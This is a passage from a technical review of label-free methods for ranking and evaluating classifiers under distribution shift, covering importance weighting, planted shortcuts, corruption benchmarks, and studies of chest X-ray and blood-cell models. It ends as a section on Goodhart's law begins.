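The values are Spearman correlations with the true ranking. The pool included ten checkpoints from each of 28 methods, which may make good rankings easier to achieve, but the advantage over source data is still large. A hospital could likewise rank its candidate models on the labelled X-ray collection that most resembles its own scans. For classification, the labelled data must contain the same classes as the target, and Sun and colleagues note that few suitable collections existed for ordinary objects.

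### Importance-weighted accuracy

Importance weighting also relies on comparing inputs. It can change the ranking even when all candidates share the same weights, because the models are right on different examples. If 80% of source scans are light and 20% are dark, but only 30% of target scans are light, the weights increase the influence of dark scans and favor models that do well on them.

| | Accuracy on light scans | Accuracy on dark scans | Source accuracy | Weighted estimate for the target |
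|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 89% | 86.5% |

Each light scan gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each dark scan 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Model B moves ahead because it is better on dark scans. The estimates are correct if each model's accuracy on each type of scan is the same at both hospitals.

Real scans differ in more than brightness, so the team has to estimate the weights. One method trains a domain classifier and weights each source example by p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that it came from the target. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the most even weights that make selected averages of the source data match those of the target. It divides each feature, and the model's prediction, into ten bins and matches the share of examples in each bin, because matching only the mean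 of each feature would not be enough. For example, the values −1 and 1 have the same mean as −2 and 2, but a classifier with a threshold of 1.5 separates only the second pair.

Amoukou and colleagues tested this on tabular data, including American census records from different states and years. When a shift raised the model's error by 24 to 34 points, their estimate of that error was off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16.7 for domain-classifier weights. In experiments on smaller datasets, computing their weights took about five seconds. The more accurate version of an older method, from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), took over seven minutes. That method allows the labels and a few features to shift together. Like any such weights, those of Amoukou and colleagues are unreliable under concept shift. The tests also measured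 only estimation error, so they don't show how well the weights rank several models.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* tested ranking on a million checkpoints from 31 transfers. One of the methods tested was deep embedded validation (DEV), an importance-weighted loss with a correction meant to reduce noise. The correction divides by the variance of the weights, so scores can become very large when the weights barely vary. Rescaling the weights improved the rankings on the two datasets where source accuracy worked well. Even there, unweighted source accuracy was the best rule overall, and it also had the highest average performance for six of the ten training methods.

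### When the population and the data pipeline both change

Importance weighting assumes that the mix of inputs has changed. If the software that records the inputs has changed instead, the weights can make the estimate worse. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Users who listen less are more likely to cancel. But a failed link between two database tables can record zero listening for active users, whose risk of cancelling hasn't changed. Reweighting treats them as inactive and overestimates their risk.

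Optimal transport can estimate performance under the opposite assumption. It pairs each new record with a labelled old one and keeps the old label, as if only the recording had changed. Leest and colleagues compared the two methods' errors in estimating the model's F1 score:

| What changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording (failed link) | 0.16 | 0.05 |
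| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, simply assuming that performance had stayed the same gave an error of only 0.06.

Their own method handles the two changes separately. It first reproduces the known fault on labelled source data, for example by deleting the same share of values. It then reweights the examples using only variables the fault did not affect. The next table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when the population had changed and some values were missing.

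| Data | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Fault reproduced, then reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift (12 tabular datasets) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Music subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

For the F1 score on loan defaults, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than using the combined method. Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and, in these tests, assumed that engineers had identified them all. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates improved as the method received information about more of them.

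A hospital could apply the same idea to ranking. If its export software crops the edges of every scan, the hospital could crop labelled source scans the same way and compare the candidate models on them. This would reveal a model that depends on the missing edges, but it would not correct for unmeasured changes in the patients. In a twelve-week example with the subscription model, the combined method missed a sharp performance drop in week eight, when the share of users cancelling nearly doubled.

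## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts

A researcher can plant a known shortcut, or false cue, in a dataset and set how often it matches the label in the source and target data, while keeping everything else the same. If a proxy works with a weak cue and fails with a strong one, the cue must be responsible. A failure under a natural shift is much harder to trace because several things may change at once.

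### A shortcut that reverses at the new hospital

Suppose a marker in the corner of the scan matches the diagnosis for 90% of source patients but only 20% of target patients. Models A and B follow the marker, so they are 90% accurate on the source and 20% on the target, where their average confidence is 95%. Model C, which relies mostly on signs in the lungs, is 80% accurate on the source and 78% on the target, with an average confidence of 80%. Accuracy can be this low in real experiments, as in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), where standard training reached only 16.1% on Colored MNIST, the dataset of tinted digits.

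Ranking by average confidence, source accuracy or consensus selects A or B, with a regret of 58 points. Consensus favors them because they agree with each other on 97% of target scans. If C's errors are unrelated to theirs, C agrees with each of them on only 0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 33%. Average agreement with the other two models is then 65% for A and B, and 33% for C.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) can make the same error, depending on what affects model A's confidence. ATC sets A's confidence threshold so that 90% of source scans exceed it. If A's confidence depends only on how clearly the marker shows, and the marker is equally clear at the new hospital, 90% of target scans also exceed the threshold, and ATC estimates A's accuracy there at 90%.

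But suppose the lungs slightly influence A. A's confidence is 99% when the lungs support the marker and 94% when they contradict it, so ATC's threshold lies between the two. At the new hospital, the marker is misleading on 80% of scans, so only 20% exceed the threshold. ATC correctly estimates A's accuracy as 20%, although A's average confidence is still 95%. Difference of confidences (DoC) would estimate 86.5%, because it only subtracts the 3.5-point fall in average confidence from A's source accuracy.

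| | Models A and B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| True target accuracy | 20% | 78% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 80% |
| Average agreement with the other models | 65% | 33% |
| ATC, if the lungs have no effect on A and B | 90% | about 78% |
| ATC, if the lungs slightly affect A and B | 20% | about 78% |

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC stays correct as a shortcut becomes less reliable. Their proof likewise requires the classifier to give the genuine feature positive weight, and it also assumes that this feature always identifies the class.

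*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves, for a simple model with normally distributed features, that a shortcut alone can produce any level of confidence on an input with no class features.

### Changing the strength of the cue

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Generalization Error Prediction Scoring Functions*, tested how these estimates change with the strength of a cue. They paired each CIFAR-10 training photograph with a handwritten digit, which matched the photograph's class in 95%, 99% or 100% of cases. The target photographs came from another dataset, STL10, and were paired with digits that still indicated the class in one version and were random in the other.

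They compared confidence, consistency under augmentation and agreement between separately trained models. For each, they fitted a threshold on source data, which makes the confidence version essentially ATC. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| Score | Training cue 95%: kept / random | Training cue 99%: kept / random | Training cue 100%: kept / random |
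|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1.8 / 3.5 | 1.4 / 24.9 | 0.05 / 79.3 |
| Consistency | 5.6 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 55.7 | 0.3 / 87.0 |
| Agreement | 0.8 / 12.6 | 10.2 / 51.3 | 0.1 / 84.9 |

The confidence results fit the two versions of the ATC example. When 5% of the training digits were misleading, the networks could reduce their training error by learning something about the photographs, and thresholded confidence remained accurate. When the cue was perfect, the digits alone were enough to fit the training data, and all three scores failed almost completely. Trivedi and colleagues measured estimation error with one architecture, so the results don't test ranking directly. But if a pool contained one network that relied on a perfect cue and another that didn't, a 79-point overestimate for the first would almost certainly rank it above the second.

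### The curved relation between majority and minority accuracy

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied much larger pools. They trained 500 classifiers on each of six datasets, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. Three of the datasets had a misleading cue:

- In Waterbirds, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land.
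- In MetaShift, cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.
- In a modified CIFAR-10, the task is to tell things that fly from things that move on land. Most of the flying things are planes rather than birds, and most of the land ones are horses rather than cars.

In the other three datasets, some kinds of image were rare, but their rarity had nothing to do with the class.

In the paper's main example, the source contains 90% majority images and 10% minority images, and the target contains half of each. (The cue actually matched the label for 80% of source images in Waterbirds, 88% in MetaShift and 90% in the modified CIFAR-10.) The two accuracies are then

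source accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

target accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose majority images make up 90% of the source data and 50% of the target data. A model that is right on 95% of majority images and 40% of minority images has a source accuracy of 89.5% and a target accuracy of 67.5%. A model that is right on 90% of majority images and 70% of minority images has a lower source accuracy, 88%, but a higher target accuracy, 80%. With these proportions, if a model gains one point on the majority and loses between one and nine points on the minority, its source accuracy rises and its target accuracy falls.

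Liang and colleagues found that such trade-offs closely followed a curve on the datasets with a cue. As majority accuracy rose, minority accuracy first fell and then rose. Source accuracy is therefore a better guide among the strongest models than among weaker ones. The probit rescaling that Miller and colleagues used straightened the relation on the datasets without a cue, but not on those with one. On MetaShift, models trained with the IRM and V-REx invariance penalties followed the same kind of curve.

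To test whether the cue caused the curve, they varied the cue's strength in the modified CIFAR-10. They kept the number of images at 10,000, with classes of equal size and a fixed ratio of vehicles to animals, and used the same test data throughout. The relation curved more as the cue got stronger.

They also prove that the accuracy gap between the groups grows with the correlation between group and class. But the proof assumes that, once the class is known, the image contains no further information about the group. In Waterbirds the background is visible in the image, so the theorem doesn't describe a model that uses it as a shortcut.

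Agreement between pairs of models matched accuracy almost perfectly on the datasets without a cue. With a cue, agreement was consistently higher than accuracy, so agreement-on-the-line would overestimate target accuracy. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models made the same mistakes because they relied on the same cue. Overestimating every model's accuracy equally wouldn't change the ranking, but models that rely heavily on the cue agree especially often with each other, as A and B do, so a consensus ranking favours them.

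### Confident models that disagree

A perfect cue can also make models disagree. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and coloured every training image red, green or blue according to its class. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on uncoloured images of the digit 0, which the networks had never seen. They measured

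disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If three networks are each certain of a different class, the average prediction gives each class a probability of one third. The entropy of the average prediction is 1.10 and each network's own entropy is zero, so disagreement is 1.10, the maximum. If all three networks instead give every class a probability of one third, the average prediction is the same but disagreement is zero.

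The networks trained with the perfect colour cue were almost fully confident, yet disagreed with each other nearly as much as possible. Networks trained without colour showed a wide range of confidence and disagreement. The colour-trained ensembles also disagreed on some uncoloured images of familiar digits, where their accuracy was 41%, compared with 97% for ensembles trained without colour. The charts cover only the 20% of images with the most uncertain predictions, so they may exaggerate how often the ensembles disagreed on familiar digits.

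This result is compatible with the findings on agreement. For models to share mistakes, they must have learned the same cue, and that cue must be present in the target. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the target photographs still had backgrounds, so models that relied on the background tended to make the same wrong predictions. Wimmer and colleagues removed the colour, which the networks had probably all learned to use. Nothing in their training determined what they should predict without it, so their predictions differed.

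Models can also disagree because they learned different cues. If A and B followed separate markers that were unrelated to pneumonia and to each other at the new hospital, they would agree on about 50% of scans instead of 97%. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn the same shortcut and not disagree at all. So strong disagreement between confident models is a useful warning, but models that agree may still rely on shortcuts.

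Networks trained on the same data may well learn the same cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks of six sizes on data with one simple but imperfect feature and several more complex ones that each predicted the label perfectly. All six reached about 95% test accuracy. When the researchers randomised the simple feature, every network's accuracy fell to about 50%, the chance level.

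Newer models can be affected by a planted cue even if they never trained on it. *SpurLens* (2025) tested whether multimodal language models, which take both images and text, could tell if Waterbirds pictures contained a waterbird. Every model's performance depended on the misleading cue. However, the pictures are artificial composites, so some errors may come from their unusual appearance.

### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

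Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where source and target accuracy moved in opposite directions in data with no planted cue. They froze the features of ten networks trained on the Camelyon17 tissue slides and retrained the final layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher source accuracy usually had slightly lower target accuracy.

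They then trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies and showed more clearly that target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such inverse relations because of how they chose their models. When they kept only standard classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relation disappeared. These models had almost the same source accuracy but widely scattered target accuracies. Four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, also showed an inverse relation to some extent. The fifth, which uses hospital records to predict readmission, showed a mostly positive relation.

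Sanyal and colleagues show that wrong labels combined with a shortcut can reverse the correlation between source and target accuracy. They trained networks on Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same effect among more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. When the networks memorised noisy labels, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise. The regional cue alone was therefore not enough to reverse the relation in these experiments. They attribute the reversal to models being unable to fit wrong labels with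 genuine features and so relying on irrelevant ones, which the shift disturbs. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

An inverse relation is a particular problem for proxies that adjust source accuracy, such as ATC, DoC and ALine-S. In the worked example, A starts ten points ahead of C, so a proxy must subtract over ten points more from A than from C to rank them correctly. ALine-S with a single upward-sloping line cannot do this. Rules that first exclude models with low source accuracy may remove the best candidate. For example, Ye and colleagues' rule considers only models within ten points of the best source accuracy, so it would exclude C if C's source accuracy were 79% instead of 80%.

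### Pools built to disagree

If models rely on the same cue, one possible fix is to train a pool of models that rely on different features. Teney and colleagues used a penalty based on gradients, which measure how a classifier's largest logit changes when each feature changes slightly. For each training image and each pair of classifiers, the penalty is the dot product of the two gradients. It is 1 if both classifiers respond only to the first feature, each with gradient (1, 0), and 0 if they respond to different features, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

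On the tissue slides, this produced some classifiers with higher target accuracy than standard training did. But those classifiers had lower source accuracy, so a team selecting by source accuracy would have rejected them. A diverse pool may contain a better model, but the team needs a criterion other than source accuracy to find it.

Trivedi and colleagues tried a simpler method, giving the networks wrong labels for 2% of the training images so that they would learn slightly different functions. On STL10, this reduced the error of agreement-based accuracy estimates from 4.2 points to 1.2. On CIFAR-10.1, a milder shift, the error rose from 0.5 points to 1.8. They didn't test the method on the planted digits. It might not help there, because a few random label errors do little to stop a network from relying on a cue that works on almost every other image.

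*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) uses diversity to improve predictions rather than to rank models. Its ensembles raised worst-group accuracy even without group labels, and raised it further with them.

Diversity helps a consensus ranking only if enough of the models are sound. Suppose that, besides A and B, the pool contains several sound models like C, each 78% accurate with independent errors. Any two of these models agree on 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of scans, while A and B agree on 97%.

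| Number of sound models | Average agreement, A and B | Average agreement, each sound model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 33% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% |
| 3 | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 46% | 53% |

It takes three sound models to outrank two shortcut models, and even then the margin is tiny.

### Choosing models on shortcut benchmarks

Recent work on training methods for these datasets still uses labels to select models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) chooses settings by accuracy on the group of validation images that the model classifies least accurately. *ProME* (2026) trains without group labels but uses them in the validation set to choose a model. The results of these papers therefore don't show how well a team could choose among the same models without labels.

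Even labelled validation data may contain too few examples that contradict the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods for correcting shortcuts when data were scarce and the cue was very strong in both the training and validation sets, and found that the shortage of these minority examples made model selection unreliable. If a hospital has ten labelled scans on which the marker contradicts the diagnosis, misclassifying one more scan lowers the measured accuracy on that group by ten percentage points.

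Success on one shortcut dataset may not carry over to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the rankings of 22 training methods across datasets. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. They recommend using the benchmark most similar to one's own problem, and measure similarity with

K = log(probability of the worst group's labels under a reweighted model / their probability under a standard model)

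The reweighted model gives rare groups more influence during training, so a high K means the shortcut makes the task much harder. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The comparison covered training methods, not label-free proxies, but a proxy that detects a background cue in bird photographs could likewise miss a marker on an X-ray. A hospital could calculate K only for a cue it already knew about, because the formula needs labels for both the diagnosis and the cue.

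## Image corruptions compared with natural shifts and hospital data

Experiments with planted shortcuts test a proxy against one known cue. Researchers more often validate proxies by corrupting the images in an ordinary test set, which lets them create as many shifted test sets as they like. A hospital needs to know whether a proxy that does well on corrupted images will also work on scans from a new site.

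### How corruption benchmarks work

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark. A program applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity, producing 75 test sets with 3.75 million images in total. CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C are similar benchmarks for small photographs and handwritten digits.

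Corrupted test sets need no new labels, because corrupting an image doesn't change what it shows. Researchers also know how severe each corruption is, so they can check whether a proxy responds as the corruption gets worse. Natural collections offer far fewer test sets. *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2023) notes that PACS has four domains and DomainNet six. The wildlife photographs in iWildCam come from 323 cameras, but individual cameras don't capture every kind of animal, so researchers usually merge them into a few domains.

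Each corrupted set contains the same pictures as the original, so the class frequencies, the objects' backgrounds and the meaning of the labels do not change. This suits some proxies, such as confidence optimal transport (COT), which assumes that the target has the same class frequencies as the source. Because the 75 sets share the same pictures, they are not 75 independent tests.

Varying corruption severity can make a proxy look better than it is. Heavy blur usually lowers both a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a crude score will track one model's accuracy across severity levels even if it cannot rank several models.

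### From corruptions to natural shifts

Guillory and colleagues compared the two kinds of shift directly. They fitted regressions for each of 12 ImageNet classifiers on images with noise, weather effects and digital damage, and used them to estimate accuracy on other corruptions, mostly blurs, and on natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. The table shows the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

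| Basis of the estimate | New corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| No drop in accuracy assumed | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence, without regression | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | 11.3 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Domain classifier, area under the ROC curve | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Domain classifier, distance based on error rate | 5.2 | 33.5 |
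| Rotation prediction | 9.4 | 11.5 |

On new corruptions, the errors of all the regressions except rotation prediction were within 1.3 points of each other. On natural shifts, their errors ranged from 5 to 33.5 points, and the worst was less accurate than assuming no drop in accuracy. Testing only on corruptions would have given a researcher no reason to prefer DoC to the Fréchet distance.

The result also depends on the direction of transfer. When regressions were fitted on natural shifts and tested on two groups of corruptions, the Fréchet distance had errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for DoC. The Fréchet distance seems to work well on corruptions whichever data the regression is fitted on.

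On natural shifts, the DoC regression beat average confidence for every classifier except one. The regression learns how a classifier's accuracy falls as images get worse, but this classifier had already been trained on two kinds of artificially altered images. In a pool that mixes such models with ordinary ones, the regression's errors would differ between models, which can change the ranking.

Sun and colleagues built a larger natural test bed for models trained on CIFAR-10, with 180 test sets that have the same ten classes. They found 143 of these through seven search engines and photo sites, using searches such as "yellow dog" or "cartoon deer", and made the other 37 with an image generator. They compared the 180 natural sets with 188 corrupted sets. For each natural set, they fitted a regression on the other 179 and used it to estimate accuracy. The table shows the average error of these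 estimates for 40 classifiers, in percentage points.

| Method | Corrupted sets | Photographs found by keyword | All 180 new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| DoC | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Agreement between models | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The agreement method did better on the natural photographs than on the corruptions, while the other methods did worse. Cartoons were the hardest, with an average error of 9.9 points for ATC. A hospital would probably see larger errors than these, because the regressions here were fitted to 179 other labelled sets.

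The errors of confidence-based methods also varied more between classifiers on the new sets, with their variance rising from about 1 on the corrupted sets to about 6. The errors of the nuclear norm and agreement varied about as much as before. This suggests that corruptions make confidence look more reliable for ranking than it is, although the study measured only estimation error. When Sun and colleagues removed one or two classes from the new sets, the nuclear norm's estimates became less accurate, while those based on confidence scores mostly stayed as accurate or improved. Ordinary corruption benchmarks can't reveal this weakness because they keep every class.

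### LaF and the majority vote

Hu and colleagues tested ranking itself, on both kinds of shift. Their method, LaF, uses only the classes that the models predict:

1. Remove the inputs on which all models agree, since these can't separate the models.
2. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each remaining input.
3. Give each model a skill β, the share of these inputs on which it matches the vote, and each input a value α, the share of models that disagree with the vote.
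4. Assume that a model with skill β is right on an input with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)). Estimate how likely each class is to be the true label, then adjust α and β to fit the predictions better, and repeat until the values settle.
5. Rank the models by β.

In the formula, a higher α makes a skilled model more likely to be right, so after the first step α measures how easy an input is, even though the paper calls it difficulty.

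They compared LaF with methods that use 30 to 180 target labels. One, called SDS, splits the models into stronger and weaker groups by their agreement with the majority vote. It then obtains labels for inputs that separate the groups well. Another obtains labels for randomly chosen inputs. The table shows Spearman's rho for 30 models that classify digits as the blur increases.

| Severity of defocus blur | Range of model accuracies | LaF, no labels | SDS | Random labels |
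|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59–96% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 32–85% | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 10–43% | −0.02 | −0.23 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4–20% | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2–18% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

At severity 2, LaF still worked but SDS failed, even though its labels were correct. SDS used unreliable votes to choose which inputs to label, so those inputs were probably a poor sample of the whole set. From severity 3, even the best model misclassified most digits, so the majority vote was probably wrong on most of them too, and LaF did no better than chance. Labeling a modest number of randomly chosen inputs gave a useful ranking at every severity.

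LaF did much better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where its lowest correlation across 75 test sets was 0.72. The models were more accurate there, so their votes were more reliable.

The next table shows LaF's results for 20 models on each of three natural shifts: new camera locations, new reviewers and programs by new authors.

| Dataset | Rho on source data | Rho on target data | Accuracy range on source (points) | Accuracy range on target (points) |
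|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam photographs | 0.39 | 0.91 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Java programs | 0.96 | 0.85 | 22.7 | 24.4 |

The shift in the wildlife photographs made ranking easier because it affected some models much more than others. Ranking can also be easier under natural shifts than under corruptions. For example, ATC ranked models well on the newly collected CIFAR-10.2 but poorly on CIFAR-10-Noise.

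The correlations don't show how well LaF found the best models. On the Java programs, its top three included none of the true top three, despite a rho of 0.85. On the reviews, it identified the five best models with a rho of only 0.71, but any model chosen there would have been within one point of the best accuracy.

### Six X-ray models and a shortage of source labels

The X-ray study by Larrea and colleagues is one of the few to test ranking models on data from a real new site. Its proxy's best correlation was 0.943, but the proxy beat source performance mainly when few labelled source scans were available for evaluation. With 50 such scans from the MIMIC collection, the average correlation was 0.68 for the proxy and 0.61 for source performance. With 50 from CheXpert, the averages were 0.88 and 0.71.

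However, only the held-out scans were scarce. The proxy also uses labelled training scans, and the researchers kept all of these, about 30,000 for MIMIC. A hospital with that many labelled scans could hold out more than 50 of them. CheXpert, with about 450 training scans, is a more realistic test of a small source collection.

Giving the target data the same share of pneumonia cases as the source also removed one form of label shift, which a study of blood cells shows can matter a lot.

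### Fifteen blood-cell models

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 pre-trained image networks on five types of white blood cell. They trained a simple classifier on each network's features from one image collection and tested it on three collections from other laboratories and scanners. They measured performance by macro-F1, which averages each class's F1 score so that rare cell types count as much as common ones.

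All 15 models scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the source data, so those scores barely distinguished them. DinoBloom-L, a network built for blood cells, ranked first on the source data but tenth on the MLL23 collection, even though its pre-training data included MLL23. It scored 0.55 on MLL23, while the best model scored 0.70.

A corruption test would not have revealed this failure, because DinoBloom was almost unaffected by artificial changes to the stain colour yet did badly on real images from the MLL23 scanner. A domain-classifier distance would not have helped either. In a test of 11 of the networks, a classifier identified the scanner from each network's features with at least 99% accuracy, and the small differences in accuracy were almost unrelated to how much performance fell.

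Sharma and Tapadiva then tested several label-free scores on target sets with equal numbers of each cell type. The regrets are in macro-F1 and averaged over several pairs of source and target collections, but the correlations are for MLL23 alone.

| Score | Regret | Rank correlation on MLL23 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.000 | 0.89 |
| Agreement with the other models | 0.051 | 0.88 |
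| Source accuracy adjusted by agreement | 0.051 | 0.88 |
| Similarity of predicted class frequencies to the source | 0.046 | 0.50 |
| Source accuracy | 0.235 | 0.27 |
| Average confidence | 0.287 | 0.04 |

The entropy of the average prediction, called class entropy in the section on confidence scores, identified the best model every time. Average confidence was almost useless. The models' average calibration error rose from 0.004 on the source to 0.35 on the targets, so their predictions were often wrong with high confidence.

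Real blood samples contain cell types in unequal numbers, and most of the white cells are usually neutrophils. The researchers therefore resampled MLL23 to create more realistic mixtures and measured the regret again.

| Cell types in the target set | Regret, entropy of the average prediction | Regret, source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Similar to ordinary blood | 0.290 | 0.151 |
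| Mostly neutrophils | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Few lymphocytes | 0.252 | 0.122 |

The best score on balanced data was now much worse than source accuracy. Batches of 8 to 400 cells gave similarly poor results, so small samples were not the cause.

### Why unequal classes reverse the ranking

Three imaginary models are certain of every prediction. One target set has equal numbers of five cell types, and the other has 80% neutrophils and 5% of each other type.

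| Model | Entropy, equal numbers | Accuracy, equal numbers | Entropy, 80% neutrophils | Accuracy, 80% neutrophils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.61 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |
| Spreads 30% of neutrophils over the other four types | 1.60 | 94% | 1.30 | 76% |
| Calls every lymphocyte a neutrophil | 1.33 | 80% | 0.59 | 95% |

When the classes are equally common, a perfect model predicts each class equally often, so its predictions have the highest possible entropy. Mistakes that favour some classes lower the entropy, so the score ranks the three models correctly.

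When most cells are neutrophils, the score fails as it did in the earlier example with 5% pneumonia cases. A model that mislabels neutrophils predicts the rare classes more often, which raises the entropy, so the least accurate model gets the best score.

Sharma and Tapadiva did not test the agreement scores on unequal classes, and they conclude that no label-free score in their study has proved robust to label shift. Agreement may also be unreliable because it counts every cell equally, so neutrophils dominate it. In the example, the model that misses every lymphocyte, one of the five cell types, still agrees with the perfect model on 95% of cells.

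### Monitoring X-ray models as disease becomes rarer or more common

Label shift causes similar problems for accuracy estimates. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, trained classifiers for three chest conditions on each of three X-ray collections and tested them on the other two. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on data from the training collection and about 5 points on data from the other collections. The study did not rank models, but an error of 5 points is large if the candidate models have similar accuracy.

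The researchers then simulated two shifts separately. In the first, they added white bars to the sides of scans so that the bars matched the diagnosis for 80% of training images. When the bars matched less often than in training, the classifiers' accuracy fell, and the estimates fell by less. When the bars matched more often, the estimates were too low. ATC and a version of it with separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions gave the closest estimates.

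The second simulation varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. The estimates were accurate near the original 38% and got worse as the share rose or fell. As in the earlier haze example, the same scan implies a lower risk when the disease is rarer. A predicted probability of 70% that is well calibrated when 38% of patients are ill should fall to 17% when 5% are ill, but the classifier still outputs 70%.

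A change in the share of patients who are sick can change which model is most accurate. Suppose model A detects 95% of sick patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones, while model B detects 70% and clears 95%. If 38% of patients are sick, both models are about 86% accurate. If 5% are sick, A is 81% accurate and B is 94%.

Li and colleagues also tested their tool, which calibrates each class separately, under a large label shift. They trained a model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with very unequal class sizes, and tested it only on the two rarest. Class-specific calibration lowered the average error of the accuracy estimates only from 27.0 points to 21.7. They recommend checking the estimates against a small labelled target sample when the shift is severe. Their classification tests covered 197 shifts, but 190 were corruptions and only seven were skin-lesion collections from other institutions,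 so the total is a poor measure of how widely the tool has been tested on real clinical data.

### What a fair test bed would contain

A fair test would use data from many real hospitals. If a proxy fails badly at one hospital in ten, a trial at ten hospitals has a 35% chance of missing the problem, while a trial at 30 has a 4% chance. The target scans should not be in any candidate model's pre-training data.

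At each site, researchers would rank the models on the natural mix of patients, then on resampled sets in which the disease is rarer or more common. They would fix the proxy's settings and ranking before anyone looked at the target labels. They should include some sites that define the diagnosis differently, since resampling can't reproduce concept shift. Corrupted scans could still help explain a failure, for example by showing that a proxy is sensitive to blur, but those results should be kept separate from the results for real sites.

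The pool should include models from different developers and several versions of the same model, with enough strong candidates to make the choice difficult. Researchers should report the proxy's regret at each site, because a good average can hide a hospital where the proxy picked a poor model. They should compare this with the regret from choosing by source accuracy and from choosing by accuracy on 50 or 100 randomly selected target scans that have been labelled. If using the small labelled sample reliably leads to a better model, a hospital can decide whether the proxy saves enough of its radiologists' time to justify the loss in accuracy.

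## What happens when a proxy is optimised

A fair test of a proxy uses models that nobody chose or trained for their proxy scores. A team that relies on the proxy may choose and train models for their scores, and a high score may then be weaker evidence of accuracy than it was in the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. It can happen when a hospital picks the highest-scoring model from a large pool, or when someone changes a model in a way that raises its score but not its accuracy, or trains the model on the proxy itself.

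### Picking the highest score from a large pool

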